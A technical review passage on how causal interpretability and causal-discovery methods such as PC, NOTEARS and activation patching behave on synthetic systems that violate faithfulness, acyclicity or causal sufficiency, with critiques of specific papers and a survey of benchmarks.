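# Testing causal interpretability methods on synthetic systems that violate their assumptions

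## What causal interpretability methods assume and how a synthetic test works

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats it as one approach within interpretability, the broader effort to find out what models learn and why they behave as they do. Researchers often make causal claims, for example that a few dozen components carry out a task, or that a direction in the network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs) represents a concept on which the output depends. Causal interpretability methods are the procedures they use to reach such claims.

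A network's internal structure comes from training, so researchers usually don't know it and can't check a method's results against it. In a synthetic test, they build a system around a causal structure they have chosen, run the method on it and compare the result with that structure. The chosen structure is the ground truth only if someone has checked that the system really contains it. More demanding tests deliberately violate one of the method's assumptions by a known amount and track how the result changes.

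### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and possibly some noise. Its causal graph has an arrow from every direct cause to its effect. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) includes an arrow if, for some fixed setting of all the other variables, changing the candidate cause changes the value the effect's equation returns. Computer programs and neural networks both fit the definition of a structural causal model, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) relies on this to train networks whose internals match a chosen program.

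A system of three variables is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

Y = aX + U

Z = bY + cX + V

Here X and the noise terms U and V are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and the system's builder chooses a, b and c. The graph has three arrows, X→Y, Y→Z and X→Z, so X affects Z directly with weight c and through Y with weight ab. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = (ab + c)X + bU + V, so the covariance between X and Z is ab + c.

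An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a value the experimenter chooses and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting Y to 3, usually written do(Y := 3), differs from observing that Y equals 3, because a high observed Y is also a sign of a high X, which affects Z directly. Under intervention, Z changes by b for each unit change in Y, but a regression of Z on Y in recorded data gives a slope of b + ac/(a² + 1). With a = b = 1 and c = −1, the true effect is 1 and the regression slope is 1/2.

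### Three assumptions

Causal faithfulness is the assumption that every statistical independence in the data follows from the causal graph. The causal Markov condition is the converse assumption that every independence implied by the graph appears in the data. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) illustrates a violation of faithfulness with the same three arrows as above. If c = −ab, the effects of X on Z along the two routes cancel exactly and Z reduces to bU + V, so X and Z are independent even though an arrow joins them.

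The PC algorithm, a standard method, begins with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link whenever a test finds the pair independent, either outright or given the values of some other variables. On the cancelling system, it deletes the link between X and Z, leaving only the links from each of them to Y. Because X and Z are independent without conditioning on Y, the algorithm's rules point both arrows into Y, and the output is X→Y←Z. This graph omits the true arrow between X and Z and reverses one of the others. More data makes the algorithm more likely to return this wrong graph.

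Without the cancellation, PC keeps all three links but cannot direct any of them, because several graphs share the same pattern of independences. In a neural network, the order of the layers can supply the missing directions, and most structure-learning methods for activations use that order.

Acyclicity is the assumption that no variable causes itself through a chain of other variables. Many algorithms search only among acyclic graphs, so they cannot return a graph with a loop, whatever the data.

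The remaining assumption, causal sufficiency, is that no unrecorded variable affects two or more recorded ones. Such a variable is called a hidden common cause or hidden confounder. If b is zero in the small system, so that Y has no effect on Z, and X is deleted from the record, Y and Z are still correlated. A regression gives a slope of ac/(a² + 1), and PC draws a link between Y and Z where no arrow exists. FCI (Fast Causal Inference), a relative of PC, allows for hidden common causes and can mark the link as ambiguous, but it produces a less definite graph.

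Interpretability research also uses the word faithfulness in a second, unrelated sense. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task. Circuit faithfulness is a score for how well the circuit reproduces the whole model's output when researchers replace everything else, for instance with average activations. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines it as a ratio, the share of the gap between a fully disabled model and the intact one that the circuit recovers, so 1 is a perfect match. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a difference, so 0 is perfect. The score measures what the circuit can do. As *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) stresses, it doesn't show how much the intact model depends on the circuit, because other parts may compensate for its removal. Neither a perfect score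 nor a bad one shows whether the system satisfies causal faithfulness.

### Why a known network can still break them

The three assumptions seem at first to hold for a feed-forward network, in which information passes through the layers in one direction. The wiring is known and has no loops, and a researcher can record every activation. Geiger and colleagues observe that in this sense the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model are already known, and that its smallest parts, unlike those of a brain or an economy, can be measured and manipulated with perfect precision.

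A complete record of a language model would be useless as an explanation, so researchers study a few attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text) or the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features in a large dictionary). Anything they leave out can be a hidden common cause of the variables they keep. For example, the prompt affects all the activations, and if the record starts at a middle layer, the earlier layers affect every activation in it.

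*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning graphs from activations. Yin, Wei and colleagues write that causal sufficiency, independent noise and linearity all hold only approximately in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and they do not invoke the theorems that require these assumptions.

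Their remark about noise points to a separate problem, which is that activations are deterministic given the prompt. Suppose that X causes Y, Y causes Z, and X fully determines Y. Once X is known, Y provides no further information about Z, so the data contain an independence that the graph does not imply. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses this chain to show that PC is unsound when one variable fully determines another. Summary variables cause the same problem. If an analyst defines a variable as the mean of several activations, those activations determine it, and *Factored space models* (2024) shows that faithfulness then fails even when the mean is the quantity that matters downstream. The small system avoids the problem because U and V give Y and Z variation of their own. In a real network, that variation has to come from whatever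 the analyst did not record.

Redundancy causes a different problem because it can hide a component's role. The best-studied example is the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses for indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit's backup heads appear unimportant until researchers disable the main heads, and then they take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their importance grows once the main heads are disabled. This ranking recovers the documented backups with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best ranking computed on the intact model scores 0.665.

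Trained models also contain pathways that work against each other. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied how four language models judge statements true or false. Of 81 internal directions downstream of the main signal, 52 reliably pushed against it and 16 passed it on. These proportions can't be generalized to other networks, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions linked to words for truth and falsity. Opposing pathways also need not cancel exactly. But the results do show that the small system's combination of one positive route and one negative route is ordinary in a trained model.

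Finally, feedback can arise when computation runs over several steps, as when a language model's output token becomes part of its next input. If each step has its own variables, the arrows run only forward in time and the graph stays acyclic. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) sets up its graph this way. If an analyst instead uses a single variable for "the plan" across a whole answer, the graph has a cycle, because the plan influences text that influences the plan. Geiger and colleagues note that merging low-level variables into higher-level ones generally creates cycles, even when the original model had none. Their example is bubble sort, a step-by-step sorting procedure, which they abstract into a cyclic model whose solutions are the sorted lists.

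### Two families of tools

One family of tools uses structure learning, also called causal discovery, which estimates a causal graph from data. Here the data are activations recorded while the network processes many inputs. Yin and colleagues fit a sparse regression that predicts later activations from earlier ones, while *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) fits an acyclic graph over sparse features.

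The other family of methods intervenes on the network's activations. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Circuit discovery repeats this, or a faster approximation of it, across many components and keeps the ones that substantially affect the output. Causal abstraction is the claim that a network and a simpler algorithm respond the same way to corresponding interventions. Distributed alignment search looks for such a correspondence by learning which directions in the activations play the role of a variable in the algorithm.

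| Tool | Causal faithfulness | Acyclicity | No hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence tests, such as PC | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it; FCI does not |
| Sparse regression on activations | Tolerates cancelling paths if all direct causes are in the regression | Needs it; layer order provides it | Needs it |
| Activation patching | Does not use it, but opposing or backup paths can hide an effect | Holds within one forward pass | Does not need it for the patched part |
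| Circuit discovery | As for patching, for each component ranked | Takes it from layer order | Misses causes outside the candidate set |
| Causal abstraction and alignment search | Does not use it | Common in practice; the theory allows cycles | Does not need it, but several algorithms may fit |

The table makes the intervening tools look safer than they are. An intervention on Y cuts the arrows into Y, so a hidden common cause cannot produce a false effect of Y on Z. But when c = −ab, an intervention on X has zero measured effect on Z, because each unit of X changes Z by ab through Y and by −ab through the direct arrow. The experimenter can detect the direct arrow only by changing X while holding Y fixed. Intervening methods do not need causal faithfulness as a statistical assumption, but the same cancellation can occur in the effect they measure.

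Unlike the linear system, a transformer has a residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, so information can bypass any component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues separate two forms of patching. In noising, the model runs on the original input and one component receives its value from an altered input. In denoising, the model runs on the altered input and the component receives its original value. The two would measure the same effect if everything downstream were additive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that otherwise the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, which depends on the state of the rest of the network. This term can be large enough to change how components rank. In GPT-2 medium, on the indirect object task, the two rankings of attention heads had a correlation of only 0.15. In GPT-2 small, the rankings nearly coincided when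 the original and altered prompts differed by a single word.

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence to set out what a researcher may claim after a successful patch. Observation supports claims about association, such as that refusal can be read off a given layer. Interventions such as patching support claims about average effects under the conditions tested. A counterfactual claim, that this particular answer would have been different had this activation been different, also needs a structural model. They urge researchers to name their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question, and to show that it is identifiable, meaning that the evidence rules out other values.

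On this account, a patch that changes behaviour shows that a set of components is enough to shift the output, but not that the set is necessary or that no other set would have the same effect. Researchers nonetheless often write about "the" circuit. In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The researchers who made those claims may not have meant the stronger reading, because the study scored claims by assigning verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs of the ladder, and some researchers use those verbs loosely by convention.

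Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions of activation patching that usually go unstated: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the behavioural measure captures the property of interest. They audited ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed assumptions in part. A further audit of 30 papers, with two human coders, also found no such section. Between 19 and 26 of those papers, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved, offered a validation score instead of an argument for why the evidence identifies the mechanism.

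The count of 0 out of 30 is weak evidence about full texts, because the coders worked from title, abstract, research strand, venue and year, and an abstract cannot show whether the body of a paper has a section on assumptions. The smaller audit is better evidence because it searched the main text, but it had only one coder. Lin and Liu also picked the first ten papers purposively, and they say that the sample cannot show how common the pattern is. These limits do not undermine their conceptual point that a circuit or an alignment can score highly while giving a wrong account of the mechanism, and that only a case with a known answer can show how often this happens.

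### The parts of a generator

A generator is a procedure that produces systems or activation data with a known causal graph and adjustable properties. It has five parts, and the small system can illustrate each one.

The first is the graph. The second is the mechanisms, the equations that compute each variable from its causes, which are linear here but can be nonlinear. Large generators vary both widely. *CausalArena* (2026), a benchmark for structure learning, uses 10 families of graphs, 16 of mechanisms and 15 of noise across 1,000 configurations, and keeps the exact graph of each configuration for scoring.

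Interpretability methods receive a long vector of activations rather than separate values of X, Y and Z, so the generator then encodes each variable along a known direction: h = Xp + Yq + Zr, where p, q and r are fixed unit vectors. If the three directions are at right angles, projecting h onto p returns X exactly. Otherwise, the projection also picks up some of Y and Z, and a method may fail because it misread the variables rather than because it misjudged the causal arrows between them. A test of the arrows should therefore start with directions at right angles or give the method the true variables.

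Overwriting Y inside a finished vector h does not change Z, because nothing recomputes it. Testing a method that intervenes therefore needs a generator that runs the equation for Z again after the change, as a network does when its later layers run after a patch.

Violation strength is the setting that moves a generator from satisfying an assumption to fully violating it. *TCD-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for time series, increases the cancellation along a second path step by step. For the small system, one could fix b = 1 and c = −1 and let a = 2 − s, with s running from 0 to 1. The total effect of X on Z is then 1 − s, and all three arrows stay in place. (Varying c from zero to −ab instead would change the ground truth, because the arrow from X to Z is absent at c = 0 and present afterward.) The correlation between X and Z falls from 0.58 at s = 0 to 0.33 at s = 0.5 and 0.07 at s = 0.9, and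 reaches zero at s = 1.

The intermediate settings matter because any small change in the weights can break exact cancellation. At s = 0.9 causal faithfulness still strictly holds, but with 500 samples a conventional test at the 5 per cent level would miss the dependence between X and Z about two times in three. With 5,000 samples it would almost always find it. Theorists therefore use a stricter condition, strong faithfulness, which requires every correlation expected from the graph to exceed some threshold. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that, in the space of possible weights, violations of ordinary faithfulness form thin surfaces and violations of strong faithfulness fill the region around them.

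The last part is a score. Graphs are usually scored by structural Hamming distance, the number of edges to add, delete or reverse to turn the estimated graph into the true one. PC's output on the cancelling system, X→Y←Z, has a distance of 2 because one arrow must be added and one reversed. For methods that intervene, the score can compare measured effects with those that the equations imply. In both cases, the score at s = 0 should be checked first, because if a method already fails there, its failure at s = 1 is no evidence about the assumption.

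### Why designing the data is not enough

Designing a dataset instead of a network does not give a reliable ground truth, because a trained network can label every training example correctly without following the rule that fixed the labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed this in *AttributionLab* for feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input by their influence on the output. They designed images in which objects in the centre and objects at the edge were both relevant to the label, and trained a network to 100 per cent accuracy on the training images, but its output depended only on the objects at the edge. An attribution method that correctly gave the central objects no weight would have scored worse when judged against the designed rule.

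Measuring accuracy could not have revealed the problem, since many different internal procedures produce the same labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. It detects certain colours in an image, counts the pixels of each and reports the most common one. They caution that a method that passes this test may still fail on other networks, though failing it shows that the method is not reliable for every network of that type.

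*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several different circuits can reproduce one network's behaviour without error, and that several different algorithms can align perfectly with the network under intervention. Training a network on a designed rule therefore does not establish which procedure it follows, and inspecting it afterwards may not settle the question.

A drawback of hand-set weights is that they tend to produce unusually tidy systems. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 transformers compiled directly from short programs and found that in 99 of them the interaction term in patching was practically zero for every component and input they tried. A patching method could do well on those 99 without being tested on the interactions that reorder its results in GPT-2. As a compromise, some benchmarks, such as InterpBench, use transformers trained to follow a circuit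 chosen in advance.

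## Two methods that learn causal graphs from language-model activations

Structure learning needs only recorded activations, so it takes much less compute than patching every component in turn. Two recent methods use it to learn causal graphs over a language model's features. One fits a graph to a single layer, and the other also uses token order. Neither has been tested on a system that violates one of its assumptions by a known amount.

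### Causal Concept Graphs

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) try to find which internal features interact while a model works on a reasoning question. They use GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, 355 million parameters) and 300 questions from each of three datasets (ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA). For each question, they record the residual stream at layer 12 and average it over the prompt to get one vector of 1,024 numbers.

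A sparse autoencoder rewrites this vector as 256 features, of which exactly 13 are active for any question. (A dictionary this small may have fewer entries than the network has features, which is a separate problem.) Meherab and colleagues keep the 64 features that are active most often and put their values in a matrix C, with a row for each question and a column for each feature. They then look for a 64-by-64 matrix W such that C ≈ CW. The entry W_ij is the weight of feature i in predicting feature j, and a nonzero entry counts as an arrow from i to j. The fit minimises

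‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W), where h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − 64.

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes weak arrows to zero. The third penalizes cycles. The diagonal of W stays at zero so no feature predicts itself.

The penalty formula above comes from NOTEARS, an algorithm that Zheng, Aragam and colleagues introduced in *DAGs with NO TEARS* (2018). Meherab and colleagues credit it to DAGMA, but *DAGMA* (2022) uses a log-determinant. The number of acyclic graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, so NOTEARS avoids searching through them one at a time. It instead uses a smooth function that equals zero exactly when W has no cycles, which lets standard numerical optimisers handle the problem.

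The function adds up weighted routes that return to their starting point. W∘W squares each weight, so positive and negative weights cannot cancel. If A = W∘W, each diagonal entry of A^k is the sum, over all routes of k arrows from a variable back to itself, of the product of the squared weights along the route. The matrix exponential is I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, so its trace includes routes of every length, and subtracting the number of variables removes the contribution of I. For a loop of two arrows with weights u and v, h is approximately u²v².

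NOTEARS increases the penalty on cycles in steps until the cycle measure h falls below a tolerance, and then deletes all weights below a threshold. Meherab and colleagues use a fixed penalty, λ₂ = 0.05, and finish with h between 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.7 × 10⁻⁴, which they treat as zero. However, a single two-arrow loop with a weight of 0.15 in each direction would give an h of about 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, and their score counts any weight of at least 0.01 as an arrow, so their graphs may still contain cycles.

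The penalty rules out loops but does not determine which way an arrow points. In NOTEARS, the direction depends on the squared error. For two variables with correlation ρ, the graph X→Y leaves a total error of Var(X) + (1 − ρ²)Var(Y), and the reverse graph leaves Var(Y) + (1 − ρ²)Var(X). Sparsity aside, the arrow in the better-fitting graph points at the variable with the larger variance. In the small system Y = aX + U with a = 1, X has variance 1 and Y has variance 2, so the fit gives the correct direction. If Y is measured in units ten times as large, its variance falls to 0.02 and the arrow reverses. Zheng and colleagues cite proofs that the least-squares fit recovers the true graph without causal faithfulness, but this example shows that any such result needs a condition on the variances. The features of a sparse autoencoder have no natural unit, so the direction of an arrow between them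 can depend on how they are scaled.

The procedure itself can also produce some arrows. The features are never negative and the equation, as written, has no constant term, so one feature can get a positive weight just because it helps fit the average of another. For example, if two independent features each equal 1 on a fifth of the questions and 0 on the rest, regressing one on the other without a constant gives a weight of 0.2. The limit of 13 active features also makes features depend on each other, because when one enters the list, another has to drop out.

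A more basic problem is that all 64 features come from layer 12. Earlier layers produce them together, and changing the residual stream at layer 12 affects only later layers. Within one forward pass, no layer-12 feature causes another, so the true causal graph over these features has no arrows. The prompt and the earlier layers are hidden common causes of all 64 features. Meherab and colleagues' graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows. These arrows could summarize dependencies that arose in earlier layers, but checking that would require recordings from those layers. Yin and colleagues' regression method avoids this particular problem by drawing arrows only from earlier components to later ones, which also makes a cycle penalty unnecessary.

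### What the Causal Fidelity Score measures

Meherab and colleagues evaluate their graphs with a Causal Fidelity Score. They count feature j as a downstream neighbour of feature i if W_ij is above 0.01. To measure the effect Δ_i of feature i, they set column i of C to zero, recompute CW, and average the resulting change over the neighbours of i. They compute this effect for the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows and for 20 random features, and pair each feature in the first group with one in the second. In each pair, they divide the first feature's effect by the second's and cap the ratio at 10. The score is the average of these ratios.

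The score is 5.65 over three datasets and five random seeds. Choosing the features by activation variance gives 3.38, by activation size 2.48, and at random 1.03. Meherab and colleagues conclude that the graph picks out features with large causal reach.

Their formula does not support this conclusion. CW is linear, so zeroing feature i changes the prediction for feature j by W_ij times the activation of i. The effect Δ_i is therefore the average weight of i's outgoing arrows multiplied by i's total activation. The calculation never involves running GPT-2 with the feature removed. The method selects features by their number of arrows in W and then compares them by their weights in W. The score would be just as high if hidden common causes had produced every arrow. The p-values below 0.0001 show only that the difference recurs across runs.

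Even as a description of W, the score is hard to interpret. A random feature with no outgoing arrows has an effect of zero, which the formula replaces with 0.001 to avoid dividing by zero. The ratio then usually reaches the cap. Meherab and colleagues report that this happens often and describe the score as a lower bound. The cap does reduce those ratios, but they suggest a cleaner comparison that uses only random features with at least one outgoing arrow. This would remove those ratios and could give a much lower score.

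Suppose half the features have no outgoing arrows and the rest have equal effects. The features with the most arrows would then score 10 against half of the random features and 1 against the other half, for an average of 5.5, even though their effects are no larger than those of any other feature with arrows.

In the same case, randomly chosen features score 2.75, so the formula does not fix the random baseline at 1, contrary to what Meherab and colleagues say. They also list the same baseline, 1.032 with a standard deviation of 0.034, for all three datasets, which is hard to explain if they computed it from three different graphs.

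When they remove the acyclicity penalty, the score drops to about 4.2, which they take as a sign that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. But removing the penalty again changes only W, not GPT-2. An acyclic graph must have at least one feature with no outgoing arrows, while a graph with cycles may have none. In the simple case above, the score would fall from 5.65 to 4.2 if the share of features without outgoing arrows fell from 52 to 36 per cent, whether or not the remaining arrows were correct. A random graph's score of about 1 also fits this account, since 226 arrows scattered over 64 features would leave only about 3 per cent of the features without outgoing arrows.

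An informative version of the test would remove the feature from GPT-2's residual stream, run the later layers and measure what changes in them. Another would generate C from a known matrix and compute the structural Hamming distance between the known graph and the estimated one.

### A model with lagged and same-token effects

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, begin from a more explicit generating model. It treats the activation vector x_t at token t, in one layer, as a linear mixture of unobserved concepts z_t:

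x_t = Az_t

z_t = Mz_t + B₁z_(t−1) + … + B_L z_(t−L) + ε_t

The matrix M holds the effects of concepts on each other at the same token, and these effects must be acyclic. Each B matrix holds the effects of concepts at an earlier token, and ε_t is noise. The method trains a linear autoencoder together with M and the B matrices, using penalties that favour independent noise and few arrows.

Many combinations of A, M and B can produce identical activations, so Song and colleagues ask how far the data determine them. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

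- The noise terms are independent of one another and of their own past, and at most one of them is Gaussian.
- The influence of past tokens dies out over time.
- There are no more concepts than activation dimensions, and no concept's direction is a combination of the others' directions.
- The matrix for the longest lag is invertible.

The theorem rules out hidden common causes by assuming that the noise terms are independent, because an unrecorded influence on two concepts would make their noise correlated.

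Under these assumptions the data determine the noise terms up to order and sign. They determine the concepts only up to an arbitrary invertible matrix, so an estimated concept may be any blend of the true ones. A corollary by Song and colleagues narrows this ambiguity to order and scale if every concept with same-token effects has at least one such effect that no other concept shares, and if the estimate makes M sparse.

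A case with two concepts shows that the corollary does not follow from sparsity in M alone. Let z₁ affect z₂ at the same token with weight m, and define u₁ = z₁ and u₂ = z₂ − mz₁. A model written in terms of u has the same noise and, once A and B are adjusted, produces the same activations. It has no same-token effects, so its M is as sparse as possible, yet u₂ mixes z₁ and z₂. The same kind of substitution removes all same-token effects from a model of any size. It also changes the lagged effects, and only their sparsity could favour the original model. Song and colleagues penalise both kinds of effect in practice, but the corollary as stated relies on M.

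An earlier version of the paper by Song and colleagues relied on a general theorem that requires the distribution of the concepts to vary with the past in sufficiently many independent ways. The final version shows that a linear model with any same-token effects cannot meet this requirement.

### The synthetic experiments

Song and colleagues first test the method on three concepts with known matrices, a random mixing matrix and non-Gaussian (Laplace) noise. They train on about 51 million samples, each two time steps long, and report that the estimated M and B closely match the true ones. Causal Concept Graphs lacks such a comparison with ground truth.

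It supports the theory less strongly. The training penalty is 10⁻³ on M and 10⁻⁸ on B, which favours the equivalent model with no same-token effects. Something else must therefore explain why training found the true M. The published B also has eigenvalues of 0.4, 1 and 1, while the theorem requires all of them to be below 1 so that past influences die out. Two time steps are too few to reveal this lack of stability.

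The larger experiments use between 64 and 1,024 concepts. One in ten possible lagged effects is present, and the same-token effects form a chain in which each concept affects the next with weight 0.5. Song and colleagues pair each true concept with an estimated one and report an average correlation of about 0.9. Their method handles much larger systems than two earlier methods, one of which ran out of memory at 200 dimensions while the other failed to scale beyond 16.

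However, the correlation is only weak evidence that the method found the right arrows. If the u variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation would still be about 0.87 even if the method had recovered u instead of z and so found no same-token effects. Song and colleagues don't report how many arrows were missing or false at this scale.

They also say that the synthetic experiments enforce the theory's structural conditions. The data are linear, the noise is independent, no unrecorded variable affects two concepts, and effects within the same token follow the order that the estimator imposes. The experiments therefore show that the training procedure can work when these conditions hold. They cannot show whether the method fails gradually or abruptly when the conditions are violated, or whether a user could detect the failure from its output.

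The model does not fully match real activations. The theorem allows at most 768 features for the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, but Song and colleagues extract 3,072 for their main examples. (They also trained a version with 768, which was less stable.) One arrow they found runs from a feature for "APPEALS" to a feature for "AFFIRMED" later in the same legal document.

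A transformer passes information between tokens from one layer to the next, so changing this layer's activation at "APPEALS" cannot change the same layer's activation at "AFFIRMED" when the text is fixed. The arrow reflects a regularity of legal writing, which the model may well have learned, not a causal path between the two recorded variables.

Song and colleagues also divide the weight of such an arrow by the standard deviation of all the weights to measure how much it stands out. Their method scores 19.95 on legal text, compared with 0.54 for a regression on ordinary sparse-autoencoder features. Part of this gap may come from their sparsity penalty, since a matrix of mostly tiny weights has a small standard deviation.

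### NOTEARS and PC on attention heads

Mechanistic Validity, an online catalogue of methods for validating interpretability claims, proposes in *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)* to run general-purpose structure learning on a transformer, with its attention heads and MLPs (the feed-forward blocks that follow attention in each layer) as the variables. The learned graph would then be scored against a known circuit by structural Hamming distance.

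NOTEARS would work as described above, with component activations in place of C. PC instead uses independence tests to decide which links to delete, as in the three-variable example earlier. It tests each pair on its own, then given one other variable, then given two, and so on. For linear data, a common test uses the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two variables after a regression removes the influence of the others. Whenever PC deletes a link, it records the set of variables that made the pair independent.

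PC then uses these sets to direct the remaining links. Suppose X and Z are both linked to Y but not to each other. If Y was not in the set that separated them, PC directs both links into Y, because a common effect does not make its causes dependent unless one conditions on it. If Y was in the set, the data fit X→Y→Z, X←Y←Z and X←Y→Z equally well, so PC leaves the links undirected for the moment. Finally, if one direction of an undirected link would create a cycle or a new pair of arrows into the same variable that the tests have ruled out, PC chooses the other direction. Links that remain ambiguous stay undirected in the output.

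Mechanistic Validity warns that the absence of hidden common causes and causal faithfulness may not hold perfectly in neural networks, and treats the learned graph as a hypothesis to check by patching. The PC script does not exist yet. The example command for NOTEARS uses 40 prompts, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so many different sets of weights could fit the data exactly, and the result would depend on the sparsity penalty. If researchers found the reference circuit by patching a trained model, a large distance between it and the learned graph could mean that either graph is wrong.

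### Concepts in words, without a reference graph

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, apply causal discovery to concepts that a language model names. In a diagnosis task, for example, the model lists concepts such as headache or sensitivity to light and marks which diagnoses each one supports in a given text. It then rewrites the texts in chains of 11 steps, aiming to change one concept at a time. An algorithm called σ-CG, which allows cycles, fits a graph to the results. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues impose the condition that the text affects the prediction only through the concepts.

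They applied the method to three models and three classification tasks. Because no ground-truth graph exists for this process, they checked whether each concept's parents predict it better than other sets of concepts do, and whether the graph is stable. Neither check separates causes from other predictors, because an effect can predict its cause, two concepts with a hidden common cause can predict each other, and both relationships can be stable.

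The data collection may also hide strong effects. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues accept a rewritten text only if at most one or two concepts other than the target have changed. If one concept controlled four others, changing it would tend to change all four, and they would reject the text.

### Which assumption each method needs tested

Causal Concept Graphs should first be tested on data with hidden common causes. A generator could produce 64 features from a few unrecorded variables, with no causal links among the features, and increase those variables' influence from zero. The correct graph is empty at every setting, so every arrow the method draws is an error. Computing the Causal Fidelity Score on the same output would show whether the score distinguishes a graph of false arrows from a true one.

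Song and colleagues' method needs a similar test of its assumption that noise is independent. The generator would keep their linear equations but add an unrecorded influence on two concepts, and the score would count wrong arrows in M and B as well as correlations between concepts. A separate experiment should raise the number of concepts above the number of activation dimensions, because if one experiment violated both assumptions, it would be unclear which violation had caused a failure.

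When PC is applied to attention heads, the most important assumption to test is causal faithfulness, using systems where pathways cancel and components determine one another. NOTEARS does not require faithfulness, so more relevant tests are omitting heads that affect several recorded heads, and rescaling activations to see whether arrows in the learned graph reverse. General benchmarks already vary several of these assumptions for both algorithms, but they use tabular data and time series instead of activations.

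σ-CG removes the need to assume acyclicity in Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' method. What remains open is the assumption behind their filter, that changing one concept should disturb at most two others. A system in which one concept controls a known number of others would test it, with that number as the violation strength.

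## Causal-discovery benchmarks that break assumptions on purpose

Building a general benchmark for PC, NOTEARS and related methods requires working out how to hide a common cause, how to make the effects along different paths cancel, and how to tell whether a method found the arrows in the causal graph or only an artifact of the simulation. A test on activations would raise the same problems.

### The standard recipe

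*The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers usually simulate data. They first draw a random acyclic graph. It may be an Erdős–Rényi graph, where every possible arrow has the same chance of appearing, or a scale-free graph, where new variables tend to attach to variables that already have many links, so a few hubs form. They then choose the mechanisms, most often linear weights with Gaussian noise. Finally, they compute the variables for each sample, causes before effects.

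Data made this way satisfy most assumptions automatically. The table includes every variable, the noise terms are independent, and randomly drawn weights have zero probability of cancelling exactly. Many simulations even use the same equations that the method fits. A high score then shows that the method solves the problem its designers intended, but it is little evidence that the method works on data from other sources.

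Brouillard and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on causal discovery from major machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2024. A fifth used only synthetic data. Of the studies with simulated data, 86 per cent scored only the structure of the graph, and 9 per cent checked whether the learned model predicts the effects of interventions, although a simulation makes that check easy.

### Eleven methods under six violations

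Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching*, ran 11 methods on more than 60,000 datasets, for a total of over two million experiments. In their baseline data, each variable is a random nonlinear function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, which suits most of the methods. The graphs have 5 to 50 variables and the datasets 100 or 1,000 samples. They then change the baseline in one respect at a time:

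- **Hidden common causes.** Each pair of variables has a 10 or 20 per cent chance of sharing an unrecorded cause.
- **Cancelling paths.** Wherever one variable affects another both directly and through a third, they adjust the mechanisms so that the two routes cancel.
- **Measurement error.** They add noise to each recorded variable, with 0.2 to 0.8 times that variable's own variance.
- **Dependent samples.** Each variable also depends on its own value in the previous sample.
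- **Distorted outputs.** They cube the result of each variable's equation.
- **Linear mechanisms.** They replace the nonlinear functions with linear ones and the Gaussian noise with non-Gaussian noise.

Most of the methods first put the variables in causal order and then use the same regression procedure to decide which arrows to keep. Montagna and colleagues score the two stages separately. The ordering error is the share of true arrows that point backwards in the estimated order, so a random order scores about a half. The F1 score for the final graph penalises both missing and false arrows. The plots of the main results cover dense graphs with 20 variables and 1,000 samples and use random guessing as the reference, so the findings mostly concern which methods beat chance.

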